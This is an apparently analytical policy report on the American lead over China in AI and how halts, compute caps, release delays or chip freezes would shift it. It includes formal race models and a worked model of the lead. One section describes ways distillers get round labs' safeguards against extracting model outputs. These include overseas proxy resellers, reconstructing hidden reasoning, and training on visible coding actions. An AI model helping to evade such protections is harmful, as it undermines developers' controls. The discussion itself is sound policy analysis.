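### Models that outsiders cannot test

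Epoch AI dates each model from its public release. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It adds two months to correct for this, which makes the lead about nine months. The two months are one writer's estimate, but Epoch also warns that held-back models can make its measured gap between open and closed models too small.

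A release delay would make the error larger. Suppose American companies kept developing at full speed but held each new model three months longer than they do now, and Chinese progress did not change. The published lag would shrink by about three months while the real lag stayed the same. Someone watching only the benchmarks would conclude that the delay had let China catch up.

### Compute

The lead looks much larger in compute. Avi Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research. His figures are from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). The other ratios in the table come from 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (an older piece), and an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank,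 as reported by ChinaTalk.

| American to Chinese compute | What the ratio compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours |
| 16 to 1 | Compute available to the top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | IFP, in ChinaTalk |
| 9 to 1 | AI compute of the two countries | Parrack |
| 5 to 1 | Compute of the two countries, older estimate | AI Futures Project |
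| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |

The ratio of 50 to 1 is so high because it leaves out imports. China makes few advanced chips but uses many American ones. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips, smuggle others, and rent many more in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. A count of chips inside China would miss the rented ones. Companies can also lose access to rented chips quickly. After the US tightened the rental rules in 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

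The 9 to 1 and 16 to 1 estimates differ partly because the first compares countries and the second compares laboratories. A country's total includes chips at companies that build no frontier models. If American laboratories control a larger share of their country's compute than Chinese laboratories do of theirs, the ratio between laboratories will be higher than the ratio between countries. 80,000 Hours uses the same 16 to 1 as a ratio between countries, which is hard to reconcile with Parrack's 9 to 1. ChinaTalk is more specific about who the IFP estimate compares.

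A single American laboratory has a smaller compute advantage than its country because it shares the national total with strong rivals. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that each of the American tech giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. The ratio between laboratories could still be much lower, since the giants use many of their chips to serve cloud customers.

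The estimated lead depends on which compute ratio is used. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, it adds about three and a quarter months. At that rate, Parrack's 9 to 1 gives a lead of about ten months and his 3.5 to 1 gives about six. Epoch observes a lead of six to seven months. Compute alone could explain that lead if 3.5 to 1 is the right comparison. If 16 to 1 is right, something else must be closing about half the gap, which IFP attributes to distillation.

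Compute is an input, so it is a better measure of what a developer could do than of what it has done. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot run every step in parallel. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls affect a whole industry more easily than an individual training run. China can therefore train a few models close to the frontier and still have far less compute for running them. Parrack estimates that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China at equal quality.

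Electricity, data and talent are poorer guides to the lead. Qian accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips. Developers in both countries pretrain largely on the same internet, where only about 1.1 percent of the content is in Chinese. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

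### Revenue and users

China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Revenue affects the lead because it helps pay for the next generation of models. But it is a poor measure of how widely people use Chinese models, since users can run open weights without paying the developer. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its own model on top of a Chinese one, according to The Decoder. Revenue and user numbers are also weak evidence of which model is more capable.

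### Leads between companies

The leading American companies are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. Among the models they released between February and April 2026, OpenAI's best scored 159.4 on Epoch AI's index, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. OpenAI led Meta by about four points, or roughly three and a half months of progress.

The order had changed by late 2026, when Anthropic had the top public model on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI, Google and Meta were behind it but ahead of every Chinese developer. The trailing American companies were still competing. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on that index, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. By mid-September it was ninth, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), and newer models from Meta and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, were among those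 that had overtaken it.

These rankings weakly support the claim, which Sacks attributed to Anthropic and OpenAI, that the two companies were pulling away from everyone else. They show the American companies as a group moving ahead of Moonshot, but they don't show how far Meta or SpaceXAI trailed the top two, or whether that gap was growing. The claim could still be true of the two companies' unreleased models.

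With leads this short, even a brief delay can matter. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. At its recent pace, the index rises about 1.7 points in that time. In the spring Anthropic was 1.1 points ahead of Meta, although the margin of error on each score was several points.

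## How a halt changes the lead

The American lead in AI averages about seven months, but China could take longer than that to catch up if American companies stopped development and Chinese ones did not. Chinese developers learn from American models and ideas, so they would probably slow down too. A halt would also affect how much money and how many chips each side gets. Some of these effects favour the leader and others favour the laggard.

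### What happens to each side

Those who make the catch-up accusation point out that the laggard can keep working. A leader that stops completely loses up to a month of its lead every month, while one that runs at three-quarters of its usual pace loses about a week.

A halt may also keep the leader from extending its lead. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a company with more compute can run more experiments and so discover more efficient methods, and this advantage will compound as models do more of the research. If so, a slowdown that left the American lead at seven months would still leave the United States worse off, because its lead would otherwise have grown.

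A slowdown also gives the laggard fewer new models to copy, which favours the leader. Companies at the frontier have no better model to learn from, so they rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times reports that American companies spend more than half their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A laggard can train its own model on the solutions this expensive process produces. The article compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

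Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, seems to share this view. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude, Anthropic's model, could at best keep closing the gap. Another outlet reported a more pragmatic reason, that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

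The laggard could keep learning from the models already on sale, so the loss would not affect it until it had learned what it could from them.

Ideas keep spreading during a halt, which helps those who are behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct a rival's methods from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, within seven months of its release. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to help others do it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories soon had reasoning models of their own.

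Normally the leader discovers new secrets as its old ones leak. During a halt, the old secrets keep leaking but nobody discovers many new ones, so a halt that binds both sides equally can still help the laggard. The laggard could not train a better model until the halt ended, but it would then start with more of the leader's knowledge than it had before.

A halt on development would let the leaders keep selling their existing products. OpenAI and Anthropic already earn far more than their Chinese rivals, and they could keep collecting that revenue while spending less on training. They would lose some of it if a trailing rival that was free to continue released a better model, or if customers decided that a cheaper one was good enough. Businesses have been slow to switch so far. Anthropic, which sells closed models itself, says that businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed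 frontier models. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt American laboratories' revenue but doubts that Chinese laboratories would necessarily gain what the American ones lost.

Companies can also keep accumulating chips unless the halt covers them, which favours the United States over other states. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. American companies that kept building data centres during a pause in training could therefore restart with a bigger advantage in compute. The size of the increase depends on the chips that China rents abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in a syndicated report carried by NDTV that preventing these rentals would mean monitoring data centres in several countries, and that any restriction would be a matter of degree.

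Among companies, accumulating chips during a halt could favour a laggard. Google trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, but the AI Futures Project had estimated that Google had more compute than OpenAI. A halt that let companies collect chips but not train on them might suit Google very well.

### How much comes from following

Whether the American lead survives a slowdown depends largely on how much of China's progress comes from fast-following. The most detailed estimate comes from the think tank IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk.

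IFP credits the top American laboratories with a 16-fold advantage in compute, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that China recovers about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, based on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its own reasoning model, R1. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the one that Epoch AI measures.

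The agreement with Epoch's measurement is encouraging, but it does not prove that distillation accounts for the missing months. Anything else that helped Chinese developers make up for their lack of chips would leave the same gap. If their compute disadvantage is actually smaller than 16 to 1, there may be little to explain.

ChinaTalk extends the estimate to every kind of fast-following, which it calls "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind others. Besides distillation, this includes using stolen secrets, published methods and cheaper training materials. In its hypothetical example, one of two identical laboratories waits a few months, buys the same datasets and training exercises as the other for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else.

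ChinaTalk concludes that China would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States at all. This is hardly more than IFP's figure for a China without distillation, so losing the other kinds of following would widen the gap by a month at most. ChinaTalk's figure leaves out the two months that ChinaTalk adds to the American lead for models kept in-house. Including them would make the gap 15 to 16 months, if the gain from following stayed the same.

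Neither estimate is precise. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce and that estimates vary a good deal. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. That is about the same proportional increase as in IFP's estimate, but the Hindustan Times article starts from a gap of only three to six months.

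The available experiments also test a very different situation. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. This is a large gain, but the small model was learning from a stronger one made by the same company. A developer trying to match the American frontier with a large model needs far more data and may gain much less.

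Some specialists think distillation matters less than IFP's figure implies. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a starting point, and that the major gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. It adds that China has plenty of experts who could write the data, and that laboratories distil because it is much cheaper and easier. War on the Rocks attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects stopping distillation to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

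ChinaTalk replies that Chinese efficiency cannot explain much of the gap. It cites Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better methods faster. American companies can run more experiments and adopt the efficient methods that Chinese companies publish.

This disagreement matters for a halt. Suppose China has made up 6.5 months of a 13-month disadvantage. If it did so by distilling American models, an American slowdown would take away some of the help, but if it relied on its own engineering, it would keep that advantage whatever American companies did. The specialists agree that Chinese developers do both, but nobody has measured the proportions well.

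The proportions probably differ from skill to skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven, and largest where a laboratory has not yet built its own way of training a skill. Coding may be one of the skills that Chinese developers have copied most. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed roughly 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese distillers, and about 13 million of these belonged to a MiniMax campaign that concentrated on coding. In September it described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges that also targeted software engineering. A slowdown might therefore hold Chinese developers back most in coding, which AI systems also need to help build their successors.

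### Can laboratories block distillation?

American laboratories have had some success in limiting distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who are extracting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers harvest 90 to 99 percent less data. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of people trying to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, and that the company now charges for requests even when its model detects distillation and refuses to answer.

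These are the companies' own figures, and they measure the data distillers collect, not how far the distillers fall behind. A laboratory that lost 90 percent of its data might still have the most useful 10 percent. Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

Some workarounds already exist. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

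Coding ability is especially hard to protect from distillation. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the developer can see Claude's actions, such as editing a file or running a test, even if the reasoning is hidden. A distiller can check whether the code works and train a model on the actions that produced it. To stop this, a laboratory might have to restrict access to its models so tightly that it would lose many honest customers.

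Blocking distillation would lengthen the lead, but it might encourage Chinese developers to become more independent. They could pay experts to write training data, as the practitioner at Zyphra suggests, or invest more in reinforcement learning. Anthropic is optimistic that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, and its estimate depends on the government enforcing them well.

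### A worked model of the lead

The following model was made for this report and uses illustrative numbers. It leaves out money, chips and many other factors to show how the leader's pace and the laggard's dependence interact.

Let L be the lead in months. The leader's pace is p, where 1 means its full speed before the halt. The laggard has a pace of its own, q, and gains an extra kL by following, because a laggard that is further behind has more to learn. The lead then changes each month by:

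dL/dt = p − q − kL

If the lead L is 7 months, the laggard's own pace q is 0.5 and k is 1/14, following the leader adds k × L, or 0.5, to the laggard's pace. Its total pace is then 1, the same as the leader's, so the lead stays at seven months.

If the leader slows to p = 0.75, the laggard at first still moves at 1, so the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month each month. As the lead shrinks, the laggard has less to copy and slows down too. The lead is about 5 months after a year and eventually settles at 3.5 months, where both sides move at 0.75. In general, it settles at (p − q)/k.

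A laggard that kept its full speed despite the halt would continue to gain a quarter of a month each month. The lead would shrink to 4 months after a year and disappear after 28 months. The table shows the results for other paces.

| Leader's pace | Laggard depends on following: lead after a year | In the long run | Laggard keeps full speed: lead after a year | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
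| 1 | 7 months | Stays at 7 | 7 months | Stays at 7 |
| 0.75 | 5 months | Settles at 3.5 | 4 months | Gone after 28 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | Shrinks towards zero | 1 month | Gone after 14 months |
| 0.25 | 1 month | Gone after 15 months | Laggard 2 months ahead | Gone after 9 months |
| 0 | Laggard 1 month ahead | Gone after 10 months | Laggard 5 months ahead | Gone after 7 months |

The laggard overtakes the leader if p stays below q for long enough, because it is then faster even without copying. Fast-following only delays this. A complete and indefinite American stop that did not bind China would therefore end the American lead in seven months without fast-following, or ten months with it.

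Whether the laggard depends on the leader makes little difference over a single year of mild slowdown. With p at 0.75, the lead is 5 months under one assumption and 4 months under the other. Over several years, the leader keeps half its lead under one assumption and loses all of it under the other.

The long-run result also depends on q, whose value nobody knows. If following supplied a quarter of the laggard's original pace (q = 0.75, k = 0.0357), a leader at 0.75 would be 4.6 months ahead after a year, and its lead would keep shrinking towards zero. If following supplied three-quarters, the lead would be 5.3 months after a year and would settle at about 4.7.

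IFP's estimate cannot settle the value of q, because it says distillation closes half of a 13-month gap, which is not the same as supplying half of China's pace. IFP's reasoning suggests that q could be higher than 0.5. If a 16-fold advantage in compute produces a steady 13-month lead, a laggard left to itself would eventually match the leader's pace while staying 13 months behind. In the model, a laggard with nothing to follow would instead fall another six months behind every year. If IFP's reasoning is right, a long slowdown would shrink the leader's lead more than the model indicates.

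The model can also represent Amodei's proposal to combine a slowdown with a crackdown on distillation. If the United States halved k while slowing to 0.75, the lead would stay at exactly seven months. That would answer the accusation that he is helping China catch up, but it would lend some support to the Chinese complaint about containment. Without the slowdown, the same crackdown would have let the lead grow towards 14 months. Amodei's package would therefore preserve the current lead but give up the seven months that a crackdown alone would eventually add.

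Companies have less room to slow down alone. Suppose the leading company is six weeks ahead of an American rival that has plenty of compute and needs to copy very little, with q at 0.9. If the leader slowed to 0.75 and the rival did not, the rival would overtake it in less than eight months. This is one reason companies want their rivals bound by the same rules.

### What a smaller lead does to caution

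A leader may use its lead to be careful, so a halt that shortens the lead could make development less safe afterwards. Researchers have used formal models of technology races to study how a lead affects safety, but none of the models described here includes a halt.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

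When every team knows the others' capabilities, the top team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the top team's safety is s and the second team lets it win, the second team's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be roughly its expected payoff. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the top team's safety were any higher, the second team would be tempted to undercut it.

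With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, for example, the top team can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If a halt reduced its lead to 0.2, its safety level would fall to 0.4 and the chance of disaster would rise to 60 percent. Anthropic makes a similar argument without the mathematics, warning that a neck-and-neck race with China would pressure companies to release models without proper tests.

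Having fewer competitors also makes disaster less likely in the model. When enmity is at its maximum and capabilities range from 0 to 0.9, the chance of disaster is 70 percent with two teams and 85 percent with five. Rules that shut out smaller companies could therefore make the race safer in the model, even if LeCun and Sacks were right that such rules protect the leaders.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities tends to increase the danger. This would be a problem for a halt, since outsiders have to inspect developers to verify it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, states that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is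 usually less risky than each state knowing only its own capability.

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out some features that matter for a halt. In its model, teams' capabilities are fixed, so they can't learn from each other, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. No government can set a minimum level of safety either. A halt that came with compulsory tests might make leaders more careful even as it reduced their lead.

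*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, focuses more on the laggard. It models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance over three levels. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a more or less powerful version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. The technology is safe at the third level. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

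The main result is that a close race can be either safer or more dangerous than an unequal one. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to give it much hope of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard gambles on deploying it early, and the leader may take more risks to win first. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can achieve the same performance more safely.

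A halt that narrows the lead could therefore help or harm safety, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it is always harmful when the teams know one another's capabilities. It might ease the desperation of a laggard that is already close. But Stafford and colleagues expect a hopeless laggard to become more reckless as it begins to catch up. If China were in that position, cutting the American lead from seven months to three and a half could be worse than leaving it unchanged.

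They also found that a small improvement in safety can increase the total risk, because it leads states to deploy a powerful technology that they had considered too dangerous. Larger improvements reduce the risk. A halt too short to produce more than partial safety advances might therefore backfire, though this is less likely when enmity is high, because states then deploy their most powerful technology anyway.

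Both states in this model have the same chance of advancing in each period, whatever the distance between them, so this model also leaves out fast-following. The authors compare only a few levels of knowledge and concentrate on the safest outcome the rivals could reach. They advise against treating their results as a general reason to widen or narrow gaps between great powers. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better; in their model, greater enmity never reduces the danger.

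Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a reckless laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. However, the experimenters had designed unsafe development to be faster, and the participants were not running AI companies.

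*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the deal because it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is in a middle range, so a halt that changed the gap could also change whether such a deal was possible.

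## Choosing what to halt and for how long

A halt can restrict the models that companies train, the compute they spend on research, their release dates or the chips they buy, and the choice affects who gains. The table compares five designs, assuming the same rule binds the leader, a close follower a few weeks or months behind, and a distant follower, such as a Chinese developer seven months behind.

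| Design | Leader | Close follower | Distant follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a threshold | Stops at the threshold | Soon reaches the threshold and draws level | Works at full speed until it reaches the threshold |
| Absolute cap on research compute | Loses the most compute | Loses nearly as much | Loses little or nothing |
| Proportional cut in research compute | Keeps its advantage in compute | Keeps its place | Keeps its place, and the leader pulls away more slowly |
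| Delay of public release | Keeps its technical lead but loses sales | Keeps its place, unless it was about to release a model | Has only older models to learn from |
| Stop to chip purchases | Keeps the largest stock of chips | Cannot buy its way ahead | Stays short of chips, but the shortage stops growing |

### A ceiling on training

The 2023 pause letter asked for a ban on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Suppose governments banned training above the leader's current level for six months. A follower two months behind could catch up but would then have to stop. A follower seven months behind could keep working throughout and finish about a month behind, or slightly more because the leader would produce no new models for it to copy. A ceiling far above today's models would restrict nobody until the leader reached it.

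A six-month halt may be too short to delay the leader. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If they were right, a leader that could keep preparing during the ban would start its next run on schedule.

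A ceiling on training compute also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make compute go about 3.5 times as far each year. At that rate, a developer could obey the ceiling for a year and then train a model that would have needed 3.5 times the permitted compute at the start of that year. The leader would probably benefit first, since it has the most chips for experiments, and followers would benefit as its methods spread.

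In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer a threshold based on danger. If pacing becomes necessary, they want governments to specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and to give companies that pass this point an incentive to move resources into safer work. They also want policies that do not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. These aims could conflict, because the leader would normally reach the threshold first and slow down while less careful followers continued.

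### Limits on research compute

Several proposals from 2026 would limit the compute that companies use for research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for internal research and development. Other proposals set a percentage limit, which affects leaders and laggards very differently.

A simple calculation shows the difference. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.87 times as fast, close to Parrack's estimate of 1.9. The table applies that rule to a leader with 3.5 units of compute, a close follower with 3 (an invented figure) and a distant follower with 1.

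| Rule | Leader's speed | Close follower's speed | Distant follower's speed | Leader's speed divided by distant follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Everyone halves compute | 1.32 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 1.87 |
| Only the leader halves compute | 1.32 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Absolute cap of 1 unit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Halving everyone's compute slows research by 29 percent but doesn't change the ratios between their research speeds. If only the leader halves its compute, it is still faster than the distant follower but slower than the close one. A cut that keeps the United States faster than China might therefore leave any American company that made it alone slower than a close rival.

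The absolute cap makes speeds equal without removing the existing lead. A leader that was seven months ahead would stay seven months ahead if the others relied only on their own research. In practice they would also learn from the leader's earlier work and gradually catch up. The square-root rule leaves out this learning. It predicts that without a halt the American lead will keep growing, but the measured lag has stayed around seven months, so the rule is better for comparing designs than for forecasting.

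*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the most specific percentage cap on the compute used for capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and companies would then move compute from capabilities research to other uses. In one example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve their successors) by a year.

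A cap on the share of compute used for research can cut some companies' research more than others'. Under a 15 percent cap, a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for research would lose 77 percent of its research compute, while one that uses 30 percent would lose half. Companies with few customers probably use a larger share of their compute for research, so the same cap could cut their research more.

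One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises the same problem more sharply. It would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to run models for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. A laggard that could not find enough customers would have to leave chips idle. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to stop them from disguising capabilities research as safety work. That would help followers, since any resulting advance in capabilities would be public.

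If a percentage cap binds only American companies, its effect on the race with China depends on how much more compute they have than Chinese companies to begin with. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory both spend 64 percent of their compute on research, and only the American one has to cut this to 15 percent. If the American compute advantage is 3.5 to 1, as Parrack estimates, the American laboratory would be left with 0.82 times the Chinese laboratory's research compute and about 0.91 times its speed. If the advantage is 16 to 1, as IFP estimates, it would have 3.75 times the research compute and would still be almost twice as fast.

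Another option in the AI Futures Project's plan would let a company use only models it finished training at least nine months earlier to help with research. If the rule applied to every company, each would work with its own older models and their ranking would change little. If it applied only to American companies, a Chinese developer seven months behind could use its newest model, which would be about two months more advanced than the one its American rival was allowed to use.

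A stricter version would bind only the leader. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. He was describing what a company that claims to want a slowdown ought to do, not asking for one himself. He argued that the frontier would "by definition" stop advancing. But followers could use the model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier.

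The AI Futures Project's ideal rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would favour companies with safer methods, whether they were ahead or behind. But it would rely heavily on judgement, and the project warns that a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. A government would have less room to do this with a compute limit.

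### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack argues that it can. He assumes the safety case for pacing is sound and asks how much a slowdown would harm American national security. His version of pacing caps research compute but lets companies keep deploying AI.

Parrack's central argument is that the United States has enough compute to slow down and still extend its lead. In the units used above, the American laboratory needs only 1 of its 3.5 units to match its Chinese counterpart's research speed. If it used 2 units, it would work about 1.4 times as fast as its counterpart and could still put more than two-fifths of its compute into safety and security.

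If the two countries' models became equally good, the American advantage in running them could exceed nine to one. For example, if the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack's figure of 17 assumes that American laboratories together match China's research compute. If three laboratories each matched it, the ratio would fall to 15.

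Parrack also suggests that a slower pace might lose no time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these delays, though they do not show that it would have. He adds that a slowdown would give American laboratories time to protect their models and research from foreign spies, which matters because a lead is not worth much if China could quickly steal it.

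He considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that pooling matters because training a frontier model depends more on having enough chips in one place than on a country's total. When the leading American training runs used about 100,000 chips, CSIS thought that China had enough to match them. But it expected a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030 if trends continued, which would make pooling less effective. By the square-root rule, China would have to combine the compute of three or four of its leading laboratories to match the speed of one American leader.

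Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. If the Chinese laboratory doubled its compute, the American one would still be 1.32 times as fast, the same as if it had halved its own compute. If both happened, the American laboratory would be only 0.94 times as fast as the Chinese one. The United States could therefore keep its speed advantage after either a large cut in its own compute or a large failure of export controls, but not both.

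The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that American companies could speed up again if China were about to dominate. With their full compute, they could theoretically make up a two-month deficit in a little over two months. That assumes someone notices the deficit in time, which is difficult if the best models are secret. Parrack's figure of 1.9 also applies to laboratories with equally capable models. If China had better models to help with its research, more American chips might not be enough.

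ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion about limits on inputs such as compute or AI assistance, and expects the United States to lose a sizeable part of its lead under them but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a laboratory back less than one might expect. ChinaTalk infers that the United States could regulate its companies without first agreeing terms with China.

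The size of that chunk depends on how much lead time a compute advantage provides. IFP's figures imply that halving American compute would eventually shorten the lead by about three and a quarter months. Alexander gave compute more weight in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equating a tenfold advantage with one to two years. By his figures, halving compute would shorten the lead by 3.6 to 7.2 months, and the upper end equals the entire lead that Epoch measures.

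### Delaying releases and stopping chip purchases

ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example in which China gains six months of progress by following the United States. If American laboratories delayed each model's release by an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The balance between the two countries' best models might hardly change, but American companies would lose sales and public tests would understate their lead.

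An equal delay for all American companies would mostly preserve the order of their releases. If the delay were voluntary, however, a close follower could take the leader's customers by ignoring it. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A company with such a rule may stop delaying as soon as a rival does.

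Halting chip purchases restricts the growth of compute but leaves existing models and research alone. In the model used by *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can reliably complete. A purchase ban could therefore slow the leader considerably, but only once its existing chips were fully in use.

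Such a ban would lock in the present distribution of chips. A trailing company could no longer catch up by buying more, even if it had the money, while a company that already owned a large stock would keep it. A freeze in both the United States and China would preserve the American advantage but stop it from growing. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that Nvidia's H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than China's best chip, and that Huawei expects its own chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's. China might therefore do better with the freeze than without it, and a ban on American companies alone would help China more.

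In the closest published proposal, from October 2026, more than two dozen researchers called for a pause on frontier training of perhaps ten years, enforced by ending production of chips that can train new models. Manufacturers would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but cannot train new ones efficiently. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips restrict certain operations needed for training. The United States would keep a large advantage if companies could keep training with the chips they already owned. If governments also took those chips out of use, the advantage would shrink to the models and knowledge developers already had.

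### Spending no more than the lead

Alexander described a "surgical pause" that would begin just before the development of dangerous AI, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and end just before the nearest rival caught up. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, he wrote, the right length would be 1.9999 years. In theory, a single leading company could do this without anyone else's agreement, because it would be using up its own lead. Amodei's limit on how far democracies can slow down applies the same rule to states.

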